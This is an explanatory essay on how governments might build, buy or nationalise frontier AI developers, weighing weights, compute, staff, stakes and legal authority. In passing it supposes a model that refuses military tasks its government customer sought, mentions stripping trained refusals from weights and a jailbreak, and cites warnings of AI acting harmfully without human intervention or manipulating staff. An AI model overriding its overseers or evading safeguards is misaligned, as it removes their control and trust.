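# How governments could take control of frontier AI: building it, buying a developer, or nationalising one

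## What a government would be trying to acquire

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Current ones, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, write software, carry out research and work through long tasks with little supervision. A handful of private companies build nearly all of them. Governments already use and regulate these models. In February 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) and the developer Anthropic had a dispute over military uses of Claude. Since then, people in and around governments have argued about whether a state should build such models itself, buy a company that does, or nationalise one.

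Unlike a steelworks, a frontier AI developer might not keep making its product after a government takes it over, because making frontier models depends on people who can resign as well as on files and buildings.

### The leading developers

The leading developers are a small group of American companies. The essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* names OpenAI (the maker of GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and "maybe xAI" (Grok). jhallard, the blogger who wrote it, spent a few years on the technical side of one such company.

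OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies. Anthropic priced its first public share offering on 18 November, with trading on Nasdaq to start the next day (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI is not yet listed, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to list in 2027. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, and xAI is part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which went public in June 2026. A government that wanted DeepMind or xAI would have to separate it from its parent or deal with the parent as a whole.

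Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines also build large models in the United States. The main Chinese developers are Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, and the specialists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Most of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model and anyone can download it.

### The parts of a frontier capability

A trained model consists of its weights, a long list of numbers. Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the open-weight models in a July survey by the investor Tunguz (2026), has 2.8 trillion of them. At one or two bytes each, they take up about three to six terabytes and fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Closed developers keep the sizes of their models secret, but they are probably similar. Weights are therefore the easiest part to copy, steal or seize, and a copy works as well as the original for anyone with enough chips to run it.

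They also lose value quickly. jhallard calls a model that a government has forced out of a developer "a depreciating asset" that falls behind the best closed models within a quarter and may fall behind what a capable hobbyist runs at home within a year. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones gives a rough check on this, since it shows how long a secret copy stays better than what anyone can download. The research institute Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag of six to seven months, while the UK government's AI institute estimates four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models* gives the longest estimate. It compared models across 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months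 on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure deserves more weight, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

The four-month figure may understate how far open models lag the frontier. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on its capability index, and estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points is about seven months of progress. Either the frontier moved faster than its trend in 2026 or the lag is a bit longer than four months. A reasonable estimate is that a copy of today's best weights gives a head start of four to ten months.

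The recipe for producing the weights consists of datasets, programs that generate synthetic training data, training code, notes on architecture and test suites. These are also files, so a government could copy or seize them as easily as the weights, but using them is harder. jhallard argues that a rival knows at once what to do with extra chips, whereas an algorithmic improvement that depends on one developer's architecture may not work with another's. jhallard also says that training runs succeed or disappoint for reasons the staff cannot always explain, and that what worked for the last model is only a starting point for the next. A government that had the files but not the people who wrote them could probably reproduce the last model after some delay, but would find it harder to improve on it.

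Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power for training and running models, is the part most like ordinary industrial property. A government can buy, build or requisition it, and it keeps its value for years, whereas model weights keep theirs for months. jhallard estimates that converting an existing data centre to a new user takes weeks, while new chip orders take months or years.

A developer may own very little of the computing hardware it uses. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to its share prospectus (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and all four are also its competitors. Compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, while its entire capital spending for the first half of the year was only $482 million (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Whoever took over Anthropic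 today would get contracts and hardly any computers. Tully adds these contracts up to $630 billion, 70% of it non-cancellable, so the new owner would owe that share whether or not it used the machines. (Other totals run from Forlini's $542 billion to roughly $800 billion, apparently depending on which agreements one counts.) Anthropic has started to buy chips and lease dedicated sites, which will gradually give it more that a state could physically seize. Google, by contrast, already designs its own chips and runs its own data centres.

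A government would also want tacit knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which experimental results to trust, which trend to bet a training run on, and who understands a brittle piece of software. It cannot copy or seize this knowledge. It can only persuade the people who have it, and they have other offers. Anthropic now spends more than $100,000 per employee per month on wages (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers move freely between rivals, and jhallard adds that many of the most important ones are already rich enough to care more about the mission than about earning more.

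Even companies have had mixed results when trying to acquire tacit knowledge by offering high pay. Meta hired researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars but, according to jhallard, still did not return to the frontier. That is one case, and Meta may have failed for other reasons, but it suggests that a state could also struggle to build a team this way. A team maintains its tacit knowledge by working together and loses it when its members scatter, so the risk that researchers would leave is a major consideration in arguments about state control.

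This dependence on people may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", or having its models do the research that produces their successors. If that works, capability moves from the staff to the weights and compute, which are the parts a state can seize. jhallard concedes that this would undo much of his own argument. In his view, a developer that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, while one that relies on 15 executives and a great deal of automation looks more like a defence contractor. He doesn't claim to know how far this automation will go, and no one else has a good estimate either.

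The last part is the business, including its customers and the revenue and data they provide. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about twice what it spent on compute; at the end of 2025 it had earned less than it spent. Customers now pay for the computers that train the next model. Their use of the product also produces training material, such as records of which answers people preferred and where the model failed. A government could seize the stored records or buy the company that holds the contracts, but it could not make customers stay, especially foreign ones.

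No one has data on how quickly customers would leave during a year of disruption under a new owner. jhallard imagines a spiral in which the product gets worse, customers leave at renewal, and revenue, funding and data shrink together. The one relevant episode in 2026 was milder. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic's models were weak for a time compared with their rivals in the third quarter, but revenue still rose 45% on the previous quarter, to $16.8 billion. Growth slowed, but customers did not leave en masse. One bad quarter is little evidence of what a year of disruption would do, though.

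### Access, direction and control

A government can have three degrees of power over an AI developer. Access means it can use the developer's models. Direction means it has a say in how the developer builds its models, or in who may use them and for what. Control means it can govern the organisation by appointing and dismissing its leaders, setting its budget and choosing what it works on next.

The United States already has a good deal of access. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. An executive order that month also set up a voluntary 30-day process for agencies to examine new models before release. This kind of access lasts only while the company cooperates, and the model keeps whatever behaviour the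 company trained into it. In jhallard's scenario, the government wins better contract terms, but the model itself then refuses military tasks. A copy of the weights on the government's own machines is more secure, because the company cannot switch it off and a competent team can strip out trained refusals, as people already do with open-weight models. But a government that cannot make the next model still has access without control, and within a year its copy will be no better than many other models.

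The clearest example of direction is the restriction that US officials temporarily placed on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. They believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was limited and the restriction unjustified. Although the government owned no part of the company and managed none of its work, it decided who could use the product. The Cairo Review notes that it remains unclear which body had the authority to do this.

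Buying a developer's shares may not give a government control of it, as Anthropic shows. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. The founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A government that bought every ordinary share on the market would hold at most 49.9% of those votes and could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. To control Anthropic, it would need the trust's powers and the founders' share, or a law that overrode both.

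### Why governments want power over developers

A government that only wants to use frontier models needs the least power. An army or a tax office, for example, needs access to good models, renewed as models improve. An older, well-tested model will do for some military purposes, but a lag of six months may matter in cyber operations, where small advantages compound. If the developer forbids the intended use, the government also needs the power to direct the developer.

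Denying the models to rivals is more demanding, because holding a copy does not stop anyone else from having one. The state needs the power to direct security, sales and the release of weights at every domestic developer near the frontier, and even that only delays rivals. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a March 2025 post that leans towards taking government control seriously, notes that states slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a great deal, missile technology somewhat, and cryptography hardly at all. Weights can be copied as easily as cryptography, while chips are more like missiles, which is one reason to expect denial to work better on compute than on models.

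A third aim is to prevent accidents and misuse. Anthropic warned investors that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Prevention requires the power to inspect training, delay a release and stop a system that misbehaves. This is a deep form of direction, and it again has to cover every developer, because a state that owned one careful developer would have done nothing about a careless one. The March 2025 post gives an argument for going as far as control, which is that fewer independent projects mean fewer chances of disaster. It also describes the drawbacks, which are that control would concentrate power in a few officials' hands and make the race between states more hostile.

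A government that only wants to share AI's wealth with the public doesn't need any control over a developer. Anthropic has a class of non-voting stock, mostly held by business partners, with the same economic rights as ordinary shares, and a public fund could hold that. Taxation would also work. President Trump showed interest in public stakes in AI developers in June 2026, after his administration had taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocked his party for the reversal.

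These aims also conflict. The wealth comes from selling models widely, so denying them to others would reduce it. A government that cites all four reasons at once has not yet specified what power it wants.

### The routes and the five tests

Five routes are open to a government:

- **Building.** The state founds its own developer, with public money, its own compute and staff it recruits.
- **Buying.** The state pays willing owners for a company or for a share of one.
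- **Nationalising.** A law transfers a company, or a controlling part of it, to the state whether or not the owners agree. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants this because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs.
- **Controlling without owning.** The state gets its way through contracts, rules, security demands and threats. The Cairo Review calls this soft nationalisation and thinks it is already under way in the United States.
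- **Leaving developers private.** The state buys what it needs as a customer and otherwise keeps its distance, as Adam Thierer urges in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Five tests apply to each route. The first is whether the government gets access, direction or control, and which parts of the capability that covers. The second is speed. The best model keeps its lead only for months, so a route that takes three years is worth taking only if it ends in the ability to make new models. The third is cost, which includes the price, the compute bills that come with a company, and any value the takeover itself destroys. The fourth is legal power, since a president, a legislature and a willing buyer can each do different things. The fifth is staff, meaning who would do the work afterwards and whether they are the people who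 made the capability valuable.

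## Building a state developer from scratch

A government that builds its own developer needs neither a willing seller nor an expropriation law. If the project works, the state fully controls an organisation that can keep making new models. No government has yet built a frontier developer this way.

### The case for public AI

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, by Sitaraman and Pascal, is the fullest American argument for building a state developer. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre that Ganesh Sitaraman directs, published it in September 2024. The paper uses "public AI" to mean data centres, data and models that the state owns and runs, together with regulation of private AI companies in the style of public utilities. The state's models would exist alongside private ones.

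Their main worry is that a government with only one or two possible suppliers becomes dependent on them. It has to accept their prices, and a supplier whose leaders disagree with a policy may withhold something critical. They cite Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite network that Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who worked on government supercomputers before he moved into the AI industry, asked in *A critique of the call for public AI* when a major technology company had ever withheld products over a political difference, and could not picture a successful one doing so. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic comes close to an example, although Anthropic wanted to rule out particular uses of Claude, not to cut the government off.

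Sitaraman and Pascal also expect companies to neglect work that earns nothing, including safety research. They argue that a government that wants to lead in safety research needs its own frontier models to experiment on. They would also prefer that public employees in a classified facility be the first to encounter a dangerously capable system, because Congress and the press can hold them to account and they have no commercial reason to release it early.

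A state developer would reduce the government's dependence on private companies only if it could catch up with them enough for agencies to choose its model. Safety researchers could get much of what they need without a state developer, through deep access to a company's models. A more modest argument is that even a mediocre state developer would give the government officials who can build AI systems themselves. They would be better at judging contractors' bids, and contractors who know this will probably ask for less money.

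In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive work (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Despite the name, the recommendation was closer to a procurement plan than a state laboratory, since the Commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

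Neither proposal has produced a state developer. In 2024 Sitaraman and Pascal identified three small federal steps towards one: a pilot scheme that gives researchers computing time, a Pentagon platform for building models, and FASST, an Energy Department initiative for which President Biden's budget requested $455 million. They criticised all three for relying on private infrastructure. The main federal effort since then is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. He compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose is to apply AI to science, and it has no mandate to race to AGI.

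### From a budget to a frontier model

The times below are rough estimates for a US project that has political backing and starts without a team or a data centre.

Money comes first, and ordinary appropriations are slow. The White House asked for the FASST money in March 2024, for a fiscal year that began that October, and Congress often finishes its spending bills months late. Six to eighteen months is realistic, or a month or two if Congress treats the project as an emergency. (The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each took about half a percent of GDP in their peak years, according to Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. That share would be roughly $150 billion a year today.)

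Finding a site is easy, because the Energy Department already owns 17 national laboratories and a lot of land. Power is harder to get, because a large new campus can draw a gigawatt, about the output of a big nuclear reactor, and connecting or generating that much takes one to three years. A government in a hurry would lease an existing data centre, which might take only weeks to convert. An option between the two is to convert another kind of building, as xAI did in 2024 when it fitted out an empty factory in Memphis in about four months and brought in its own gas turbines.

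New chips take another six to eighteen months, though the project could order them while builders work on the site. The government could probably use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first, but the chips would then come out of private developers' orders, so the state would catch up partly by slowing those developers down.

Gathering data can also run in parallel and should take six months to a year. A state has decades of experimental results and classified records that no company can get, but it lacks companies' records of customer use. Software is less of an obstacle than it sounds because, as Lockwood points out, much of the software developers use for training is open source.

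A frontier team needs at least a few hundred researchers and engineers. Even if they were willing to join, recruiting them and getting them security clearances would take about a year, and government pay limits make this the step most likely to overrun. The team would then need six to nine months for small experiments, a main training run of a few months, and the further training and testing that turn a raw model into a usable one.

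The first large model would take two to five years with new buildings, or it might take a year and a half with leased computers and emergency money. A government should treat the shorter figure as the best case. xAI took nineteen months from Musk's announcement of the company in July 2023 to the release of Grok 3, a model near the frontier, in February 2025, and it had one of the world's richest men paying and no procurement rules to follow.

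Private developers will keep improving their models while the state builds its first. Suppose the first state model is only as good as the best models were when the team settled its design a year earlier. If the team then improves its models one and a half times as fast as private developers do, it gains six months on them each year and catches up in two years. If it only matches their speed, it stays a year behind. Private developers also use their own best models, some of them unreleased, to speed up their research, while a newcomer can use only the models they choose to sell.

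A state developer a year behind the frontier would also be behind the best open-weight models, which trail the frontier by only four to ten months. The state would have spent tens of billions of dollars on a model less capable than one it could download for free. Its model would have a known origin, which matters for classified work, but most agencies would use the better one. Starting from an open-weight model and training it further could save months, but the best of them are Chinese, and Congress seems very unlikely to pay for a national AI project that begins with one.

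### Agency, laboratory or company

How long recruitment takes, and whether it succeeds, depends partly on who employs the researchers.

A civil-service agency would employ its staff directly. Ministers or department heads could redirect its work without renegotiating a contract, and the government would not become dependent on a contractor. This option is closest to what Sitaraman and Pascal want. They blame decades of contracting out for weak government technology, including the failed launch of the federal health-insurance website, and hope for "a more affordable mission-driven staff".

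Lockwood calls the staffing assumption the most egregious problem with their paper. "You can't go down to the local Walmart and just buy AI expertise," he writes. He also doesn't think the government can train its own experts and keep them, because they will see that companies pay more. In his view, people will keep leaving for the private sector until the government offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. He objects to comparing frontier AI with a health-insurance website because the website requires far less specialised skills.

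The Vanderbilt paper partly answers this objection. Sitaraman and Pascal list hiring as a critical part of the plan, and they want public employees to replace consultants who charge high rates for uneven work. Public employees can be cheaper than those consultants, and can be good at assessing bids or adapting a model to an agency's needs. But Lockwood is right that a team that trains frontier models has to attract people away from companies that pay as much as Anthropic does, so "affordable" is the wrong word for it.

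In a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the site, sets the mission and funds the work, while a university or company employs the staff and manages the work. UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory this way. The staff are not civil servants, so civil-service pay scales do not apply to them, although the Energy Department still limits the pay it will reimburse. Lockwood thinks that these laboratories and their suppliers have built the closest thing the United States has to national AI infrastructure, and that the Vanderbilt paper insults them by ignoring it.

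This form dates from the Manhattan Project. The Army took charge of the atomic bomb programme in 1942 and relied on contractors rather than turning large numbers of physicists into soldiers or civil servants. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, and Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge. The Army supplied money, land, security and first claim on scarce materials, while the contractors brought experience in hiring scientists or running chemical plants. The first bomb test took place in July 1945, less than three years after the Army took charge.

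People keep citing the Manhattan Project because it was so fast, but it had advantages that an AI project would lack. In 1942, no company was ahead of the government or offering physicists more money to build the same thing. The war also gave the physicists a strong reason to work on the bomb. Theft was less of a danger, because a thief with the drawings still needed enormous plants to make the uranium or plutonium, whereas a thief with model weights has the finished product. And a bomb that worked in 1945 still worked in 1950, but a state laboratory that built a frontier AI model would have to build a better one within the year to stay at the frontier, and keep its staff while doing so.

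A state-owned company would have its own board, could set its own pay and could sell to the public. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that Congress created in 1933, already sets pay outside civil-service rules. A company is the only one of these forms that would naturally earn the revenue and gather the user data that private developers depend on. It might also offer staff shares. But Congress would have to charter it, which could add a year or more. It would also use public money to compete with taxpaying businesses, which would lobby against it from the start.

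For the United States, the contractor-operated laboratory looks like the best of these options. The Energy Department knows how to write the contracts, and a contractor has more freedom over pay than an agency does, without the government having to create a new corporation. Recruitment would still be a problem, but the contractor would have a better chance of solving it, and the contractors with the best chance are the existing AI developers.

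### What the United States is building

The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the mission as "building the world's most powerful scientific platform". The department plans to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, instruments and data with AI systems, and aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The mission is mostly a programme of grants and shared infrastructure. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year.

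Washenko (2026) reported in July, in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, that several agencies contribute to the Genesis Mission's budget of about $5 billion. Anthropic spent more than that on compute in one quarter. Some of the money may not be new. Zhang mentions reports that the office of Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, was diverting other research funds to it, but Gil disputes this.

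Private companies supply much of the rest. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists pledges from 11 partners, led by the chipmakers Nvidia ($1 billion) and AMD ($500 million), with OpenAI giving $200 million and Anthropic and Google also contributing. The $2.4 billion total is nearly half the mission's federal budget, but the companies are giving tools and credits, and the value of a credit depends on what its donor charges for the service. Large teams that applied for the mission's first $293 million of grants had to include an industry partner. Companies are involved in more of the initial 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or non-profits are. Meta says its models are powering some of the first projects, including work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

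Two years after Sitaraman and Pascal complained that public AI programmes ran on donated private compute, the largest such programme runs on far more of it. This is a sensible way to get good tools to scientists quickly, but it does not reduce the dependence on companies that worried them.

The nearest thing to a state-built general model is Genesis-Science-1, which the Energy Department announced on 7 August 2026, nine months after the executive order. A report by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026), gives the most detail. The department is developing the model with Arcee AI, an American company that makes open-weight models. At the announcement, the department had neither released the model nor published its size. Arcee's largest model has 400 billion parameters, a seventh as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

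The department wants the model to take over laboratory tasks such as modernising old Fortran programs, running simulations and recovering when a tool fails, while keeping a record that another scientist can check. It will be trained partly in "scientific workbenches", simulated research settings that include messy logs and half-finished results. People will still approve decisions about safety, computing resources and publication. The department invited universities, laboratories and companies to contribute data, with the first deadlines in August and further rounds about every three months. Each contribution must pass five reviews on matters such as scientific value and data rights.

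DeepTech also explains why the department wants open weights. A laboratory may need to run a model on its own machines, keep the same version for years so results stay comparable, or retrain it for a narrow field such as fusion. A company's online service makes all of this difficult. These are good reasons for a government to own a model, but none of them requires a frontier model. The national laboratories have already built specialised models for the same reasons, such as Oak Ridge's ORBIT (2024), a climate model with up to 113 billion parameters.

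### Safeguards for a single national project

Some proposals go further and would put all of a country's frontier development in one national project. Barnett and Scher describe three ways the United States might create one: nationalise the existing developers, set up an independent government project, or form a partnership with companies. A partnership could later turn into full nationalisation, and the project could contain one development effort or several competing ones.

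A new state laboratory would be one more competitor until the government absorbed the private developers or stopped them. Only then would there be a single national project. Any safety benefit from having fewer projects therefore depends on taking one of those steps as well as building the laboratory.

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, and they oppose a national project. They think a national project would cut the risk of misuse from high, under today's light regulation, to low, because fewer people would have the models. But they expect the risks of war and of a permanent authoritarian regime to rise from medium to high, with war more likely because rivals would see a race for military dominance. They rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high either way. These ratings are judgements,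 and people who are less worried about losing control would weigh them differently. It seems plausible that a national project would reduce misuse but increase the danger of war, whatever one thinks of the other ratings.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards, based on interviews with experts, to make a centralised government project less dangerous: rules for reporting risks upwards, procedures for pausing, a board with binding powers, audit and risk monitoring, a division to follow rivals and plan for diplomatic crises, research on verifying treaties, and limits on using AI to automate the project's own research. She takes no position on whether governments should centralise AI development.

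The pause procedure is the most specific proposal. Any technical staff member who saw signs of extreme and imminent danger could have a training run halted at once by going to a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member would then have to give the audit and risk teams a written justification, perhaps within the hour. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, ending with the board. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could misuse this power, but thinks the need for senior approval after the first hour limits the damage.

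The board would also control progress in normal times. The technical team would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe) before and after the main training run, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to new systems. Each step would need a supermajority vote of the board. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to include civilian technical experts and its powers to be backed by an act of Congress. She bases it mainly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need Senate confirmation and no more than three of whom may belong to the same party. That body can only make recommendations, but she wants the new board's votes to be binding.

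She cites the Manhattan Project as a warning. Its Interim Committee, which advised the president on nuclear matters from 1945, heard from a panel of four physicists who were not full members and whose advice was not binding. In the Franck Report and the Szilard petition, other project scientists objected to using the bomb on Japan, but they did not change the decision.

A single project would have one real advantage over competing companies: it could set a threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful domestic rival would ignore it. It would still face foreign rivals, and a president who had created the project to beat China would be reluctant to let a board stop it. The board might have to stop it often. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.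 She also limits the board to technical safety as far as possible, so that it doesn't become too powerful. The board would therefore have little say over what officials did with a system that worked as they intended.

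## Buying a developer or a share of one

A government that buys an existing developer from willing owners avoids the years a new state laboratory would spend catching up. The company keeps its team, training code, compute contracts and customers. Being paid gives the sellers a reason to help with the handover, and they are unlikely to sue over a sale they agreed to. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, contrasts recent US stakes with President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills, which the owners challenged and the Supreme Court struck down.

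Companies can consent under pressure, though. On 7 August 2025 President Trump demanded that the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel resign, and fifteen days later Intel agreed to give the government about a tenth of the company. Harrell accepts that some companies may be granting stakes under duress. The shareholders' consent also doesn't oblige the researchers to stay.

### Four kinds of stake

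A company's shareholders elect its directors, who hire the chief executive and decide what the company does with its property. The power of a stake therefore depends mostly on how many directors its holder can elect.

A hypothetical developer has a single class of shares, nine directors and a new model due out next month. The government wants to dismiss the chief executive, hold back the model and get a copy of the weights.

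A government that buys the whole company can replace the board and, within days, have the new board dismiss the chief executive, postpone a release and hand over the weights. There are no other shareholders to object. The company would still owe its customers the services they had paid for, because its contracts survive the sale.

A 60% stake gives the government almost as much control as full ownership. It can outvote all other shareholders in every board election, and the directors it elects can dismiss the chief executive and stop a model's release. The weights are harder to get because they belong to the company. If the directors gave them to the government for free, they would be taking value from the other shareholders, who could sue. The government would probably have to pay the company a fair price for a licence.

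With a passive stake of 10%, the government can do none of these things. It would receive a tenth of any dividends, but there may be none. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, expects no normal dividends from AI developers "for a very long time", according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, and many of these companies spend what they earn. Without dividends, the public would make money only when the government sold its shares.

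A golden share gives its holder a veto over listed decisions and need not carry dividends. The US government got one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. That share gives the government a say over moving the company's legal home abroad, cutting planned investment and relocating jobs. It also covers plant closures, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). A golden share in the hypothetical developer would let the government block next month's release only if the list included new releases. It would not let the government choose what the company trained next.

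| Stake | Replace the chief executive | Block a release | Get the weights | Collect dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full purchase | Yes | Yes | Yes | All of them |
| Controlling stake (60%) | Yes, through the board | Yes, through the board | Probably at a fair price | 60% |
| Passive stake (10%) | No | No | No | 10% |
| Golden share | No | If the list includes releases | No | Usually none |

A full purchase or a controlling stake gives a government control of the developer. A golden share gives it only a narrow form of direction, and a passive stake doesn't even give it access. A government that mainly wants the weights would do better with a supply contract that puts a copy of each new model on its own machines.

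### The Intel stake

The Intel deal is the main American model for a passive stake. The government agreed to pay about $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, when the market price was nearly $25. Most of the money came from grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds American chip factories, and the rest from a programme for secure military chips. The government got no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also got a warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business.

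As an investment, the stake has done very well. Trump put the gain at about $60 billion in an interview that Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. (Leaving out the warrant, a gain that large would need a share price of nearly $160.)

The Intel deal looks worse as a way to direct a company. Intel had promised to build factories in return for its grants and was running late. Harrell found that the government sped up the payments and released Intel from most of its obligations under the grants. The government therefore gave up conditions it might have enforced and received shares it had promised not to vote freely. Harrell thinks the deal probably complies with the letter of the CHIPS Act but not with its spirit.

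### Legal authority for a voluntary purchase

Almost no US statute expressly lets the government take shares in a company. The administration has instead relied on broad wording in laws that neither mention equity nor rule it out. In Intel's case, the CHIPS Act and the law that funded it let the Commerce Department give "financial assistance" and make contracts on terms it considers appropriate. For a stake of up to 15% in the rare-earths miner MP Materials, the Pentagon appears to have used Title III of the Defense Production Act, which covers purchases and support for industrial capacity. The government obtained its U.S. Steel share through a national-security review of a foreign takeover. Harrell identifies one body with clear standing authority to buy equity, the Development Finance Corporation. Congress set it up to promote development around the world, and it may invest only as a minority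 shareholder.

Buying all of a leading AI developer, or a controlling share, would in practice require Congress to act, if only to provide the money. The government can spend only what Congress has appropriated, and Congress has not appropriated anything close to the price of a leading developer. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 also bars an agency from acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency" unless a law specifically authorises it. Buying all of OpenAI to do the government's AI work would be close to what the act describes, unlike buying a 9.9% stake in a chipmaker. Harrell thinks an administration might try to get round the act with Title III, which allows some purchases "without regard to the limitations of existing law".

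A small stake is easier, but the president would still need an existing programme through which to acquire it. The U.S. Steel route requires a foreign buyer, and the CHIPS Act is for chip factories. If the shares were a gift, the government would not need money to buy them, but Deutscher reports a belief that even a gift may require an act of Congress, presumably to create a fund to hold the shares.

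Harrell thinks the administration's best protection is that perhaps nobody has standing to sue. A rejected grant applicant, a competitor or a shareholder whose stake was diluted might try. In the closest precedent, a large shareholder in the insurer AIG sued over the stake the government took when it rescued the company in 2008. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take the stake, but awarded no damages. Two years later an appeals court threw the claim out because it belonged to AIG, whose board had chosen not to sue.

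### General Motors and AIG

AIG and General Motors are also the best recent American examples of what the government does with a controlling stake. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion in return for a 79.9% stake. The rescue eventually grew to $182 billion. The Treasury put about $50 billion into General Motors and owned 61% of the company that came out of bankruptcy in July 2009.

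In both cases the government replaced the chief executive before it held any shares. The government made a change of leadership at AIG a condition of the loan, and it asked the head of General Motors to resign in March 2009, when it was only a lender. It could do this because both companies needed cash. Once it owned most of General Motors, it helped choose the board but said it would stay out of daily management and vote only on major questions such as the election of directors.

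The US government also sold its stakes in both companies fairly soon. The Treasury sold its last AIG shares in December 2012, and the rescue as a whole made a profit of about $23 billion. It sold its last General Motors shares a year later and lost more than $10 billion. A government that wanted frontier models would have to keep its stake much longer, because it would need each new model as the old one became outdated.

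Public ownership can also expose a company's pay to political pressure, as it did at AIG. In March 2009 the company paid about $165 million in retention bonuses to staff in the unit behind its losses, and within days the House of Representatives voted to tax such bonuses at 90%. AI researchers earn far more than most voters, who might resent their pay too, though perhaps less than they resented the AIG traders' bonuses.

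The leading AI developers don't need rescuing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November listing and an accompanying private share sale, more than twice what the Treasury put into General Motors. Anthropic has plenty of room to negotiate with the government, unlike Intel in 2025.

### Who would have to agree to a sale

Every leading developer is more complicated than the invented one. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the business affects. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who have decided to sell control must generally get the best price they can. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to reject a high bid from a buyer who might damage the mission,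 or to accept a lower one from a buyer who might protect it. That freedom could help or hurt a government trying to buy the company, depending on what the directors think of that government, so it matters more who chooses them.

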